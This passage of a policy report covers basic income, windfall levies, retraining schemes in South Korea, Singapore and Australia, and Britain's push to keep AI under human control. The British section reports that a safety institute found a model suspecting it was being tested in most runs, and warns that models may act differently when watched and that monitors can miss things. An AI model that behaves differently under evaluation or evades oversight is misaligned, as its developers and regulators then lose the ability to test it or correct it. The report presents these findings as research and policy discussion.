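| 15 million | 0.9 million | 1.8 million | +0.9 million |
| 30 million | 1.8 million | 1.8 million | 0 |
| 60 million | 3.6 million | 1.8 million | −1.8 million |

The net burden would therefore be less than 92 trillion won, because most taxpayers would get some or all of the tax back. The flat tax would still raise everyone's marginal rate, which would slightly reduce the reward for working more.

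The weakness here is the tax base. Revenue from wage taxes would fall along with wages, so the government would have to tax capital income or consumption. Korea's 10 per cent value-added tax raised about 82 trillion won in 2024 and would have to more than double to pay for the example.

### The rural pilot

South Korea already pays residents of some shrinking rural counties 150,000 won a month. Every registered resident qualifies, regardless of income or work. The agriculture ministry chose the first seven counties in October 2025 for a pilot in 2026 and 2027, and it has since added others. The money comes as vouchers that residents have to spend locally, so that shops in the county benefit too.

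In its September plan, the government proposed to expand the pilot from 17 counties to 35, raise the state's share of the cost from 40 to 50 per cent, and increase state spending almost fivefold, to 1.17 trillion won. Total spending would be about 2.3 trillion won, enough for about 1.3 million people, or one in 40 of the country's residents. A county of 40,000 people and its province would still have to pay 36 billion won a year between them, which is a lot for places that qualified because they were losing people and taxpayers.

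The earliest results come from Cheongsan, a township near the North Korean border. Gyeonggi Province, which Lee governed when officials planned the scheme, has paid residents there the same amount since 2022. The population rose from about 3,900 to about 4,200 in the first year and then slipped back, which suggests the payment attracted people, at least for a while. But some of them presumably came from other struggling towns nearby, and if the whole country received 150,000 won, nobody would have a reason to move for it. A local pilot can't measure how a national payment would affect population, prices or taxes.

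The national pilot will run until the end of 2027, and the government has proposed doubling its size before a full evaluation is possible. The pilot also differs somewhat from the experiment Kim Min-seok suggested in Dalian, which would have linked a basic income to the gains from AI. Its purpose is to keep villages alive, and the residents it covers aren't people who have lost their jobs to AI.

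### What happened when people got cash

Better evidence on work comes from abroad. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund, ran the largest recent American trial from 2020 to 2023. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate household incomes in Texas and Illinois. It chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month.

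*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, found that people who got the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, or roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They didn't find noticeably better jobs, and spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), by Sarah Miller and colleagues, found that stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second.

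This disappointed people who hoped that cash would change lives, although most recipients kept working and could afford more. The recipients were young adults who knew the payments would stop after three years. Someone who received permanent payments might take more risks, such as quitting a job to retrain, or might work less.

Finland's government ran a narrower experiment in 2017 and 2018. It paid 560 euros a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people aged 25 to 58, whether or not they found work. This was close to the basic unemployment benefit, so people who stayed out of work were not much richer. The main change was that they could keep the money if they took a job.

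*Removing Welfare Traps* (2022), by Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen, reports that this incentive led to no clear rise in employment in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but Finland had meanwhile introduced stricter rules for other unemployed people, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the basic income. Recipients also rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 in the comparison group, but fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey, and those who did may have been more satisfied than the rest.

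Alaska's dividend is the closest thing to a permanent payment for everyone. Residents, including children, usually get $1,000 to $2,000 a year. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began in 1982. They found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held steady because people spent their dividends in local shops, which then hired more staff. But the dividend is so small that a family could hardly give up work because of it.

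Together, these findings make it unlikely that a modest basic income would cause a mass exit from work. They are much less informative about an economy with little demand for human work, because in all three places employers were still hiring, most people around the recipients had jobs and paid taxes, and recipients who wanted more money could usually try to earn it. The researchers measured how much work people offered when they had some extra cash. If machines did nearly everything, the question would be how people live when nobody wants to pay for their work.

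The payments would also have to be far larger in that economy and last for life. Nobody has tested how landlords and shops would set prices if a whole country lived mainly on the same payment, or whether the owners of the machines would keep voting for, or tolerating, the taxes that fund it. Some results would also mean something different. Recipients in Vivalt and her colleagues' study produced less because they worked less, which is a drawback today. If jobs were scarce, the hours they gave up might go to people who wanted them.

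### Unstable profits and mobile companies

Chip profits are a poor basis for a monthly payment because they vary so much from year to year. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won in 2023, and the company owed no corporate tax for that year. Parliament's budget office expects internal tax revenue to exceed its trend by 167.8 trillion won in 2027 but not in 2029 or 2030, according to 임. A review for the parliamentary finance committee had warned in the autumn that the fund's income was unstable, Segye Ilbo reported.

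The usual response is to save in good years, as the fund's reserve does. At the first year's rate of spending, 129.2 trillion won would keep the programmes going for a little over three years without new income. The same money would pay everyone 150,000 won a month for about 17 months. A reserve can therefore sustain programmes of the present size through an ordinary chip slump, but a lasting universal payment would need a broader tax or a much larger fund. If the AI boom itself collapsed, as in the Federal Reserve's third scenario, unemployment would rise just as tax revenue from chipmakers fell.

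Lee's own objection, that companies would leave, is strong for new investment. A chip factory is almost impossible to move once it exists, but Samsung can decide to build the next one in Texas. A company choosing between two countries compares all the profit it would keep in each, so even a tax on true excess profits can affect its choice. Michael Devereux and Rachel Griffith's *Taxes and the Location of Production* (1998) found that American companies that had decided to produce in Europe were less likely to pick countries with higher average tax rates. Economists sometimes answer that a tax on true excess profits does no harm, because a project that earns more than the normal return remains worth doing after tax, but that holds only for a company that can build in just one place.

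International agreement would weaken the objection, as Lee suggested. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals, so cooperation on company taxes is possible, though slow and incomplete. Lee has shown little interest in introducing a levy before other countries do. In July he compared the arrival of AI to the discovery of fire and promoted partnerships between Korean and American companies that an official valued at $950 billion, according to The Korea Times. It would be awkward to announce a new levy to the investors in these partnerships.

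### What counts as excess, and what cash can't buy

Kang Sung-jin, an economist at Korea University, doubts that "excess profit" means anything for a private company. "What is the benchmark for 'excess'?" he asked Yoon and Jeon. The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, had defined excess profit in May as what remains after taxes, financing costs and overheads. That is net profit, so every profitable company would have excess profit.

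Governments have found workable benchmarks before, which weakens Kang's objection. In 2022 the European Union told its members to take at least 33 per cent of fossil-fuel companies' profits above 120 per cent of their recent average. Other taxes have treated a set return on capital as normal. But these methods can give different results. A hypothetical chipmaker might earn 130 trillion won this year, after averaging 20 trillion over the previous four, and have 500 trillion of capital. Its excess profit would be 106 trillion won by the European method, but 80 trillion if a normal return is 10 per cent of capital. A 10 per cent levy would raise 10.6 trillion won by the first method and 8 trillion by the second, so the company would favour the second.

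Neither method shows how much of the excess profit comes from AI rather than good management or a shortage of ordinary memory chips. This doesn't matter much if the aim is to tax unusual profits, and the government could then drop AI from the definition. It matters more if voters have heard that AI companies will compensate them for lost jobs. Samsung profits when data centres buy its chips, even if the software running on them replaces clerks in another country, and a foreign company that replaces Korean clerks may owe little tax in South Korea.

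One objection to giving people cash is that it can't replace what they get from a job besides pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested this in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They offered some refugees paid work and gave others a similar amount of cash without requiring work. Those who worked reported substantially greater gains in well-being than those who only received cash, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week unpaid. The camp is very different from Seoul, but because paid work was scarce there, it is closer to an economy without jobs than the trials in Texas or Finland are.

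Supporters of basic income can reply that it doesn't stop anyone from working, and that people also find company and purpose in caring for relatives, studying or volunteering, as many retired people do. But a 30-year-old who has never been able to get a job is in a different position from a retiree, and 150,000 won a month would neither support her nor give her something to do. The fund's accounts for young people and education come closer to giving her something to do, provided that schools and training programmes can find out what is still worth teaching.

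## Schools, training and the pace of adoption in Singapore and Australia

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, thinks algebra is still worth teaching, as is the judgement that junior staff learn at work. He explained why at a conference in Singapore on 12 October 2026: "We are trying to be a better society enabled by AI", not an "AI-driven society" (Devaraj, 2026, *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*).

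In his *National Day Message 2026* that summer, Wong had acknowledged that AI was making many workers anxious, and promised that Singapore would embrace new technologies "on our own terms". On 22 September, the day Trump told the UN that he would encourage AI, Wong wrote that it "must always remain under human control and oversight". He also joined 19 other national leaders and the European Commission in calling for international safeguards, as AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reports.

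Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's best-known promise on AI came in May, when he said that the government might be unable to save every job but "we will protect every worker". In the same speech, *PM Lawrence Wong at May Day Rally 2026*, he recalled that spreadsheets had reduced the need for data-entry clerks in the 1990s but raised demand for accountants and analysts. He expects AI to bring faster change than any earlier technology. By June he was saying that "no one knows" what it will do to jobs, according to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026). His programmes still mostly assume that, as with spreadsheets, displaced people will have other work to move to.

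### Basic skills in school

Wong said employers want people who can use AI and think on their feet. Students should therefore keep learning basics such as maths, and schools should make sure AI doesn't become a shortcut.

The government can enforce this adjustment more easily than the others Wong described in October. It pays for public schools, writes the syllabuses and runs the national examinations, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone. Even pupils who let a chatbot do all their homework have to sit the examinations without it.

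Experimental evidence supports his concern about shortcuts. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but when the researchers took it away for an exam, those students did 17 per cent worse than students who had practised without a chatbot. The version that gave hints raised practice scores even more and made no noticeable difference to exam results.

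Li Jia, an economist at Singapore Management University, argues in *Can Singapore’s ‘protect every worker’ doctrine take on AI?* (The Straits Times, 2026) that all students should have AI tools from secondary school onwards, provided that schools also change their assessments so that students still develop judgement. The Turkish results suggest that this could work if the tools withhold the answers, which ordinary commercial chatbots generally don't do.

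### Why entry-level work matters

Wong considers the workplace the bigger adjustment. New recruits usually get the routine work that AI can take over, and they learn things from it that nobody writes down. He fears that the "bottom rung of the career ladder" may break, according to AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026).

A trainee auditor might spend weeks matching invoices to deliveries. Nearly all of them match, and software could do the job in seconds. But after a few hundred she knows what a normal invoice looks like, and she notices the supplier whose bills always fall just below the sum that needs a manager's signature. Ten years later she may have to decide whether to trust an AI system's report that the accounts are clean, which would be much harder if she had never done the matching.

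In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this kind of learning with 52 software developers using an unfamiliar programming library. They gave an AI assistant to half of the developers, chosen at random. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The assistant didn't make the work significantly faster. Developers who asked it for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code. The experiment was small and measured only what people learned in one sitting, but a junior who delegates every task for three years could plausibly miss much more.

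Surgeons encountered a similar problem before generative AI. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes how conventional operations required trainees to help because the surgeon needed a second pair of hands. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon could do nearly everything from a console while the trainee watched. Few trainees became skilled, and those who did often had to practise in ways their hospitals didn't officially approve of.

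A single firm has little reason to prevent this. Suppose 20 senior auditors retire each year across ten audit firms. Each firm hires five juniors a year, two of whom become seniors after eight years, so the new seniors replace the retirees. If one firm stops hiring juniors, it saves their salaries and can still recruit experienced people from its rivals, but eight years later the industry gets 18 new seniors a year instead of 20.

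If all ten firms stop, nothing looks wrong for eight years, because earlier recruits keep moving up. Then the industry loses 20 seniors a year and replaces none of them. Five years after that, it has 200 left. By the time rising pay for senior auditors warns the firms of a shortage, a new recruit still needs eight years to become one. (The shortage would do less harm if AI could do the seniors' work by then, but the firms would also have fewer people able to check it.)

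Economists often favour subsidising the training of junior staff, because a firm that trains them pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors. Li suggests a temporary hiring credit for firms that take on graduates, jointly funded traineeships, or salary support for people in their first job. He thinks any of these would cost little compared with a whole cohort missing the start of its career.

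Singapore's existing subsidies instead help companies adapt jobs and skills. A grant run by the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), the country's union federation, funds Company Training Committees, in which managers and union representatives plan these changes. The government has added S$200 million to the grant. According to Singapore Budget's *Equipping Workers Throughout Life*, the government also covers up to 70 per cent of the cost of redesigning jobs and gives eligible companies a S$10,000 credit.

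Firms that take transformation grants are expected to help their workers learn new skills, as Devaraj (2026) reports in *S’pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely*. But firms don't have to apply, and they can redesign jobs without hiring any beginners. On 6 May, Parliament unanimously backed a motion against "jobless growth", but it put no duty on employers either, so Wong is still only asking firms to mentor juniors. In November the acting manpower minister, Jasmin Lau, said she was considering longer traineeships for new graduates, according to CNA's *More support for retrenched workers, longer training stints for fresh grads* (2026). Longer traineeships would come closer to what Li proposed.

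### Adopting AI over a decade

At the October conference, Wong described a future in which companies deploy AI at scale over about ten years. That would give displaced workers time to retrain and find other jobs. He called this the harder road and warned that mass unemployment would turn people against the technology.

Driverless vehicles show how a government can control the pace of adoption. In his *National Day Rally 2026* speech in August, Wong said Singapore would not let their adoption "run ahead of our ability to retrain and support affected drivers". Two-thirds of the country's taxi drivers are 60 or older, so many could retire during a gradual rollout. The state can keep this promise because driverless taxi services need its permission to operate.

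An accountancy firm does not need a permit to replace its bookkeepers with AI agents. For office work, the ten-year schedule is a hope, and whether it holds depends largely on competitors and on AI developers abroad. Wong's National AI Council is also responsible for promoting adoption across the economy, so Singapore, like China, is trying to speed up AI and soften its effects at the same time.

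When companies do cut staff, Wong asks them to treat layoffs as a last resort, pay benefits, give advance notice and tell the unions. The law has traditionally required less. Employers with at least ten staff have had to notify the manpower ministry within five working days after telling the worker, and severance pay has depended on the contract or on negotiation. A union that hears about a layoff afterwards can help people look for work but can't do much to save their jobs.

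Companies also decide how widely to share the gains. Wong praised the rail operator SMRT for paying every employee an extra S$1,600 after automation and AI raised productivity at one of its depots, but other companies are not required to do the same.

### SkillsFuture and support after a job loss

Singapore started SkillsFuture, its national training programme, in 2015. It now pays people to study as well as subsidising their courses, and since 2025 it has included temporary support for people who lose their jobs.

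| Support | Who qualifies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-career credit | Citizens, from the year they turn 40 | S$4,000 towards selected courses |
| Full-time training allowance | Citizens aged 40 and over | Half of previous income, up to S$3,000 a month |
| Part-time training allowance | Citizens aged 40 and over | S$300 a month |
| Workfare Skills Support (Level-Up) | People aged 30 and over who earn up to S$3,000 a month | Up to S$18,000 a year full-time, S$3,600 part-time |
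| Jobseeker Support | People aged 21 and over who lost a job involuntarily and had earned up to S$5,000 a month | Up to S$6,000 over six months |

Citizens over 40 can also take a second subsidised diploma. Since October, mid-career support has covered 140 more programmes for people who want to move into technology, shipping and offshore work, or finance, according to CNA's *SkillsFuture mid-career support to cover 140 more training programmes* (2026). Workers who sign up for selected courses get premium AI tools free for six months. Taxpayers fund nearly all of this, and participation is voluntary.

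Just over 28,000 people had used the credit by the end of 2024, about eight months after roughly two million citizens received it (Ministry of Education, 2025). Many of the others had jobs and no pressing reason to study, but someone who waits for a layoff before enrolling has to retrain on a reduced income.

The Jobseeker Support scheme now includes permanent residents, according to DollarsAndSense's *SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support Scheme*. Applicants must have worked for at least six of the previous twelve months and must take part in job-search activities. Their home must have an annual value (roughly what it would rent for in a year) of S$31,000 or less, according to the *Factsheet on SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme*.

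A 45-year-old payroll clerk earning S$4,000 a month would qualify for this support if her home also met the criteria, and later for S$2,000 a month while she studied full-time. A 32-year-old bank analyst earning S$7,000 would get neither, because his income is too high for the first and he is too young for the second. Li expects AI to put the most pressure on clerks, junior analysts and paralegals, so the income limit excludes some of the people most at risk. A graduate who has never found a job doesn't qualify either.

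The Ministry of Manpower estimated that about 60,000 residents a year would be eligible for the scheme. Between April and August 2025 it received just over 7,200 applications and approved almost 2,900, according to The Star's *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme* (2025). At that rate it would help between 7,000 and 8,000 people a year, about an eighth of the estimate. The scheme commonly refused applicants because they had left their jobs voluntarily, earned too much or worked too little in the previous year. Some eligible people had probably not heard of the new scheme or had quickly found work.

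The need for support has since grown. The share of laid-off residents who found work within six months fell from 60.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 54.9 per cent in the second, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Weighs Longer Jobless Aid as Re-employment Slows* (2026). A single quarter's fall doesn't show that AI was responsible, especially during an energy crisis. Lau said in November that the government might extend the support to more people and for longer.

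### Australia regulates companies first

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave his main address on AI, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026), at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. Like Wong, he argued that no government can stop the technology but that a country can decide how to use it. Both leaders cite social media as a case where governments acted too late. Both also want AI to create good jobs, and each has set up a central body to coordinate policy. Albanese placed his Office of AI in his own department, with immediate effect.

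Albanese wants to impose requirements on companies, while Wong mostly spends public money on workers and asks companies to cooperate. Albanese promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI and hoped to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. Large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. Companies would need the consent of Australian writers, musicians, artists and journalists to train AI on their work, and the creators would control the price.

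Albanese announced no retraining scheme or new support for people who lose their jobs. His employment minister was talking to employers and unions about AI at work, and his education minister was meeting state counterparts the same day to discuss AI in schools. The states run the schools, so the federal government can't impose a rule about basic skills as Singapore can. In 2023 the federal and state education ministers had agreed on a national framework that offers guidance on generative AI in schools.

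He saw little sign of an emergency. The week before, his employment department had found that graduate employment was high and that technology jobs were growing. *What the Prime Minister's AI address means for business* (Lai, 2026) reports that employment in software development had risen 25 per cent since late 2022. That is good evidence against mass displacement so far, though a total for all software developers could hide a fall in hiring among the youngest, like the one American researchers found.

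Albanese also recalled that his first task as a young bank clerk was to persuade customers to use cash machines. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), James Bessen found that cash machines let American banks employ fewer tellers per branch, but the banks opened more branches because each one cost less to run. Total teller employment held up for decades, then fell when phones let customers do without the branch. A worker can therefore be fairly safe from a machine that takes over one of her tasks and still lose her job to one that makes her workplace unnecessary.

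Australian workers already had protections before July that Singapore's lack, so an Australian whose employer replaces her with software can in some respects count on more support than a Singaporean can. Employers with at least 15 staff must generally pay between 4 and 16 weeks' wages to someone they make redundant after a year or more of service. Many employers must also consult their workers about major technological changes. The main unemployment benefit is about A$800 a fortnight for a single person without children, depends on income and assets, and has no fixed time limit. The national government has also legislated to support at least 100,000 free places a year at public vocational colleges from 2027.

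### What retraining has achieved

Wong relies more on retraining than Albanese does, and the evidence for retraining is mixed. Hyman's study of American workers displaced by trade found a gain of about $50,000 over ten years, which is among the most encouraging results, but a large randomised trial was less encouraging.

In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Kenneth Fortson and colleagues evaluated the main American job-training programme of the time at 28 local agencies. They randomly assigned jobseekers to be offered basic services such as job listings, those services plus one-to-one help from staff, or both plus money for training. After two and a half years, people who could get one-to-one help had earned more than those with basic services alone, but the offer of training money produced no further gain. That may understate the benefit of training, because many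 people without the offer found courses anyway and some trainees had not been back at work for long. Still, the gain came from the cheaper service, which supports Singapore's decision to combine its training and job-matching agencies.

A programme that starts at 40 needs evidence that retraining helps older workers. *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (2005), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, compared laid-off workers aged 35 and over in Washington State who took college courses with similar workers who did not. A year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 8 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women, much as it did for younger workers. This was not a randomised trial, so the workers who chose to study may have been more determined to begin with.

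Those gains are small compared with the earnings lost after a layoff. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the same three economists found that experienced workers in Pennsylvania were still earning about 25 per cent less several years after losing their jobs. If someone's pay falls from 100 to 75, a 9 per cent gain raises it to about 82, recovering roughly a quarter of the loss.

Programmes that train people for particular employers have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several randomised trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). The programmes chose industries with good jobs, screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, taught them what local employers wanted and helped them find work. They raised earnings by between a little over a tenth and more than a third. In the WorkAdvance trial, the programmes cost about $5,000 to $7,000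 per person, which a gain of $2,000 a year would repay in roughly three years. But the participants were low earners who had passed the screening, and a laid-off manager would have more lost pay to recover.

A long full-time course takes much longer to pay off, mainly because the student gives up wages. Suppose the 45-year-old payroll clerk could take another job at S$3,500 a month but studies for a year instead. She gives up S$42,000 and receives S$24,000 in training allowance, so the year costs her S$18,000. If the course raises her pay by 9 per cent, she earns S$3,780 more a year and recovers her own cost in just under five years. Recovering the full S$42,000, including what taxpayers contributed, takes eleven. (This ignores course fees, taxes and interest.)

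### If AI learns the new job too

Retraining leaves her better off financially only if the new job lasts. An AI developer may release several better models during the year she spends in class, and each can reach thousands of companies at once. If AI takes over her new occupation after three years, she will have lost money by retraining and will have to start again at 49.

Technical skills went out of date quickly even before recent AI. David Deming and Kadeem Noray found in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020) that the pay advantage of American graduates in fields such as computer science and engineering fell by about half in their first decade of work. One of the most successful programmes that Katz and his colleagues examined trained people for computer-support jobs, which mostly involve answering questions that an AI assistant can now often answer. Singapore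 has just extended its mid-career funding to more courses in technology and finance, and Li counts both among the fields whose work generative AI can do most directly.

Supporters of retraining can reply that companies adopt AI far more slowly than laboratories improve it. If Wong's ten-year schedule holds, the clerk has time to end up better off by retraining. This is probably the best reason to combine training with slower adoption, but Singapore controls the pace of adoption only in areas like transport.

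Training could also steer people towards work that AI does badly, such as nursing or wiring houses. This is sensible for the next few years at least. But if thousands of former clerks move into elderly care, their pay will depend on whether the government or families spend more on care, and funding training doesn't guarantee that.

Li hopes that many people will move up within their own field. For example, a paralegal who used to review documents could supervise AI drafting and handle the exceptions. But if one supervisor replaces five reviewers, the other four need different work unless demand grows fivefold. The supervisor also needs the judgement that people have so far gained by reviewing documents.

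General education is a hedge when no one knows which jobs will last. Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared 11 countries in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017) and found that people with vocational schooling were more likely to be employed when young than those with general schooling, but tended to lose that advantage later, most likely because they adapted less easily to new technology. Wong's insistence on mathematics fits that finding. But AI is also very good at mathematics, so the subject's value in the job market would have to come from helping people learn other things and check AI's work.

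None of these replies covers the case in which AI does nearly every job better and more cheaply than people. Wong promised to protect every worker, whatever happens to the jobs, but Jobseeker Support ends after six months and the training allowances are only for people on approved courses. If AI did nearly every job, Singapore would need to pay people without expecting them to find another one. Wong has so far resisted anything like this, and told the unions in May that Singapore offers "not Welfare" but "Workfare". Australia's unemployment benefit would be easier to adapt because it can continue for years, although recipients generally have to keep looking for work.

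## Britain's call to keep humans in control of AI

Britain, like Singapore, offers its workers AI training. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, has lately been more worried about the risk of people losing the ability to stop or correct AI systems than about jobs.

### From precipice to tipping point

His predecessor, Keir Starmer, sounded more optimistic at London Tech Week on 8 June, where he said Britain was "on the precipice of something truly extraordinary" (Moore, 2026, *‘Innovation is in this country's DNA’*). He also urged technology giants to do more to keep people safe.

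On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the House of Commons' select committees, that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He was thinking mainly of recursive self-improvement. He said this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

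Recent cyberattacks had helped to change the mood. Three days earlier, hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, and officials had taken some of its services offline. Burnham said that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack is a reason to improve computer security, but it is not evidence that AI is about to build itself, because criminals can carry out such attacks with AI that people fully control.

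Burnham admitted to the committee that he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a minister in the cabinet, but said he was now extremely relieved that he had done so, according to Freedman (2026) in *What's Plan B?*. As recently as 1 October, that minister, Kanishka Narayan, had been asking for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". He thought Westminster had too much of the latter, according to the headline of Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Burnham insisted in November that he wasn't predicting doom either.

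### The AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham relied heavily on a letter of 29 November from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that Rishi Sunak set up in 2023 to test advanced models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

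Developers mostly try to keep a model safe by training it to behave well, testing it before release and monitoring it in use. All of these can fail. Good behaviour may not carry over to situations that the training didn't cover. Tests reveal little about a model that can recognise them, because it may behave differently when tested. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs. Monitoring often depends on other AI systems, which can also miss things.

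De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This doesn't prove that the techniques will fail, but regulators require evidence that a new kind of nuclear reactor is safe before they license it. The same standard seems reasonable for an AI system that its makers may be unable to switch off.

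The letter is also relevant to how much time governments have. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2028, a few months after the G20 summit at which Burnham hopes for an agreement. The share is unlikely to rise that steadily. It could stall because the last tasks are the hardest, or rise faster because AI helps with the work. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. A government that waits for such evidence could act too late.

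### What Burnham can compel

Burnham wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- Developers build AI for good purposes, such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

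The third comes closest to the kind of mechanism that Henry Hoffmann, the Chicago computer scientist, wanted to hear about, because Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the AI laboratories. The first describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee, according to the institute's letter.

| Part of the plan | What the government can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
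| Four guardrails | Follow them when it builds or buys AI | Developers and other governments have to accept them |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Set policy for every department | Parliament has to pass any new law |
| Manchester Compact | Put AI at the top of the G20's agenda in 2027 | G20 members have to agree |
| £500 million in the Budget | Pay for model testing and cyber defences | Companies decide whether testers see their newest models |

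The AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham will chair, is the easiest part to carry out. It has no power over companies, but ministers are expected to abide by its decisions, so it could settle an argument between, say, a business department that wants faster adoption and a security official who wants more testing.

The £500 million comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It covers tests of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office does not say how much goes to each. Even a small part of it would matter to the British institute that does the testing, which has a budget of around $80 million a year. That estimate is based on an ABC News report that the institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million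 a year, or one-eighth of the British budget.

Funding does not guarantee the institute access to companies' models, however. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The same month, the chair of a Commons committee asked ministers in a letter published by UK Parliament whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. On 30 November the Labour MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's review, and asked whether the laboratories would go along with his principles. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories were worried and wanted governments to intervene, according to the fuller transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That is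 encouraging, but a company can support rules in general and still keep its most useful information from competitors.

A law could make disclosure compulsory. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary", but Burnham announced no bill on AI models. Khan (2026) objects in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws". Burnham did promise to pass a cyber security and resilience bill, which would make essential services, data centres and IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for firms that cut corners. The bill would not regulate how anyone trains a model, and it might not cover the DWP, since the government has offered only to review whether its own services should come under the rules.

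Liz Kendall, technology secretary under Starmer, doubts that British law could deal with the worst dangers, because the most powerful models are in the United States and China. If AI is going to kill people, she writes in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), "it can just as easily do it from abroad". She is right about that danger, but a national law would still be useful. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Britain could require any company that sells AI to British customers to share its test results with the institute. This would settle the question of access for products on the British market, but it would not cover a model that a company trains in California and uses only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would probably begin.

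The Manchester Compact is meant to fill that gap. Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December, and the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before then. The presidency lets Burnham set the agenda and convene the meetings. But the G20 works by consensus, its declarations have no legal force, and the United States has already rejected new international controls. Burnham may have had this in mind when he adopted the word "guardrails" and called it "President Trump's phrase", although Trump had said that AI needed no guardrails beyond a clever president.

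Washington might only sign a compact limited to incident reports and shared testing methods, which American officials already support at home. That would be worth having, but it would let each company decide how much of its research to hand over to AI. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He is offering other countries the institute's help now, and he has asked companies to let it evaluate their models.

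### What British workers are getting

The announcement has nothing on wages, incomes or retraining. On the same day, though, the employment minister Andrew Western answered a question from the MP Catherine Fookes about AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. His reply, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), is a fair summary of what other parts of government are doing:

- £23 million more for the AI Economics Institute, which will study AI's effects on jobs, productivity and living standards, including how they differ between regions, generations and social groups
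- free AI training for every adult, with the aim of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030
- AI training for more than 400,000 young people through a programme called TechFirst
- new apprenticeships, and AI placements through the Jobs Guarantee

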